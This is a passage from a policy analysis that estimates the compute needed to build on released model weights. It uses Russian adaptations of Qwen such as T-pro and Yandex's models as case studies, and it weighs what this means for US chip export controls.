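Reinforcement learning can take far more compute than continued pretraining. Cursor's own training used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the rough estimate from secondary figures, or 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. At 400 trillion operations per second per H100, that would take around 24 million H100-hours, or more than three and a half years on 750 chips. The November limit would therefore let a Chinese company do what the Swallow team did, but the company would need a licence to copy Cursor unless it had enough chips of its own.

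Experiments also add to the total. The Estonian team used nearly ten times as many chip-hours on the whole project as on its main Llama run. With the same overhead, the project around the 47,000-hour run would take about 470,000 chip-hours, or almost three weeks on 1,000 H100s. That is still modest, but it would take months on weaker chips.

Running the model for many users can soon take more compute than training it further. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. Suppose a service has 10 million users, each generating 10,000 tokens a day on a dense 70-billion-parameter model. That is 100 billion tokens, or 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, every day. The service would match the compute of the 100-billion-token training run in three days and that of the model's original pretraining in 15 months. It would need about 400 H100s running continuously at training speed, and probably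 more in practice.

Further training can slightly reduce the computing power needed to run a model. *T-pro 2.0*, which describes a Russian model discussed below, reports that a vocabulary with more Cyrillic entries cut the average number of tokens per word from 3.63 to 2.71 on Wikipedia text in eight languages. The developers also trained a small helper model to propose several tokens at a time for the main model to check, which made generation about 1.85 times as fast. These savings help an actor with few chips, but it must still supply the remaining computing power itself.

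Released weights also save compute only up to the level of the best released model. An actor that wants a stronger model must supply the compute for additional pretraining or reinforcement learning. Domyn's small gain from about 2 trillion more tokens suggests that further pretraining is an inefficient way to get one.

### Russian models on Chinese weights

Russian companies are a useful test because American rules restrict their access to chips and Russia has no open model family to match Qwen. T-Tech, the technology arm of the Russian bank T-Bank, published a 33-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. T-Tech's *T-pro-it-1.0*, the model card, describes two stages of further pretraining:

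1. 100 billion tokens of Russian web text, books, code and private data, with English text replayed because English was the base model's main language.
2. 40 billion tokens that mixed instructions with pretraining text.

T-Tech doesn't report chip-hours, but by the 6ND rule the two stages took about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is 19,000 to 31,000 H100-hours, depending on which of the two speeds above applies, or about a day on a thousand H100s.

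For the next version, *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the company started from Qwen3-32B. It replaced 34,000 rarely used vocabulary entries with Cyrillic ones, then trained the model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, almost half of them in Russian. A larger Qwen model rewrote all the answers. The team found that leaving out raw pretraining text raised the score on a Russian version of a mathematics competition from 0.60 to 0.67. The run was therefore closer to very large instruction tuning than to continued pretraining. It took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the base on 36 trillion tokens, T-Tech's run added about a nine-hundredth as many.

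| Model | Starting point | MERA | MaMuRAMu | ruMMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba's pretraining | 0.578 | 0.824 | 0.637 |
| T-pro 1.0 | Qwen 2.5 | 0.629 | 0.841 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba's pretraining | 0.582 | 0.833 | 0.677 |
| T-pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | 0.660 | 0.851 | 0.697 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | Sber's pretraining | 0.670 | 0.864 | 0.649 |

T-Tech reported the scores on all three tests, which measure knowledge and reasoning in Russian. T-pro 2.0 beat GigaChat 2 Max, which the Russian bank Sber pretrained itself, on one test and came close on the other two. Qwen3 already had most of that ability. The unmodified Qwen3 scored higher than T-pro 1.0 on ruMMLU-Pro, so a company could have beaten a year-old adaptation on that test by downloading a newer base model.

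T-pro 2.0's ability at harder reasoning came almost entirely from Alibaba. On T-Math, a set of Russian olympiad problems that T-Tech compiled, T-pro 2.0 scored 0.541 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 0.529. GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.142 and Yandex's YandexGPT 5 Pro scored 0.13. Those two models probably don't reason at length before answering, and neither does OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.106. The gap therefore reflects training method as well as ability, but T-Tech got the benefit of Alibaba's training method with the weights.

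Chip controls evidently didn't prevent either run. T-Tech served its public demonstration from two endpoints, each on a single H100, and called them "serverless", which suggests that it rented the chips. Two chips are far below the limit on rented computing power. Smaller projects need hardly more. Ruadapt, another Russian project, adapts Qwen3-8B with fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, which two chips can supply in about six weeks.

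*GigaChat Family* (2025), Sber's paper on its own models, acknowledges that most of the leading open models for Russian are Qwen, Mistral or Russian adaptations of them. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, may have started Alice AI LLM from open-source weights and then run full pretraining on its own data, according to LLM Reference's directory entry *Alice AI Models by Yandex*. The entry doesn't name the base model, and a directory is weak evidence of how a company trained its model.

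Yandex has since trained a model without inherited weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that this mixture of experts knows more facts in Russian than the much larger Alice AI LLM. The model also beat larger open base models on two Yandex-written tests of facts relevant to Russian speakers. If the directory is right about the earlier model, Yandex moved from released weights to its own, much as Cursor did.

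The new model's design helps explain how a restricted company could do that. Its name indicates that it has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so each trillion tokens of pretraining takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than half the compute needed to continue pretraining a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Because sparse models like this one take less compute to pretrain, starting from released weights saves fewer chips, though developers who train their own models still have to collect the data and run the experiments.

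Many Russian customers do no training of their own. On Yandex AI Studio, a cloud platform for businesses, Yandex's own models handled 54% of tokens in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen handled 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 7.5%. Together, these foreign open-weight models handled over 40% of the platform's tokens.

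### Does open release undercut the controls?

The argument that released weights undermine chip export controls rests on the gap between the 7 million H100-hours used to train a model from scratch and the 47,000 used to build on released weights. Washington tries to deny an actor the chips for the longer run, but a developer then publishes the model that such a run produces. Cheung's account of Chinese defence institutes that built on Llama supports this concern, although ChatBIT needed only hours on a single chip, which no export rule could realistically prevent.

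American officials considered the problem before these projects became widely known and chose not to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended against limits for now and asked the government to monitor the risks instead. The January 2025 rule also exempted published weights.

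Since then, the argument that an American release adds little has become stronger, because Chinese companies publish leading open models. For example, customers of Russia's Yandex AI Studio used Qwen and DeepSeek more than four times as much as GPT-OSS. Stopping American releases would have little effect on T-Tech, which built both of its models on Alibaba's weights.

That argument depends partly on how the Chinese models were developed. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November 2026 post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim needs independent confirmation. If it is true, Chinese releases are strong partly because the controls failed, and better enforcement could slow the supply of new base models to everyone who builds on them, including Russian companies and American ones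 such as Cursor.

A different argument for chip controls is that they still limit reinforcement learning and use after a release. The arithmetic supports this, because an actor can download the result of Meta's pretraining but still needs thousands of chips for months, or hundreds permanently, to run a popular service or a training programme like Cursor's. BIS says the November rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing controls through foreign data centres. Its limit of about 750 chips per company fits the aim of limiting reinforcement learning and use better than that of stopping continued pretraining. McFaul and Bresnick, of CSET, also argue for limiting China's access to advanced American computing power.

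Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, officials who supported H200 sales hoped that controlled access would slow China's effort to replace American chips. Democrats in Congress called the sales a huge mistake that would help the Chinese military. The outcome of this dispute determines how many chips a restricted actor has left for everything that published weights don't provide, though the dispute itself has little to do with those weights.

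### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would give two teams equal chip-hours on chips that restricted actors can get. One team would continue pretraining a released model, and the other would train a sparse model from scratch. The teams would then compare their models on every ability those actors want, not just on loss in one language. Repeating this at 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million H100-hours would show how much hardware a release replaces at each budget. The ATLAS runs had this form, but they used dense models of at most 8 billion parameters.

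Measuring what an American release adds would require training the best American and best Chinese open models further in the same way and comparing the results. Cursor's tests of possible base models came close to this, but all three candidates were Chinese, and Cursor compared them before doing its own training. Withholding the American model would hinder restricted actors if it performed clearly better, but would mainly affect users who prefer an American supplier if the two performed equally well.

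The claim about reinforcement learning and use depends on how restricted companies divide their chips between pretraining, experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Cursor's split between inherited and added compute is the best public example, but Cursor has no chip shortage and the figure excludes the compute used to serve customers. A Chinese company with few chips might use much less compute for reinforcement learning and rely more on downloaded weights. The November rule alone won't show how companies divide their chips. BIS expects data centres to check who owns their customers and how much computing power those customers get, which would show how many chips a company rents but not whether it uses them to train or run models.
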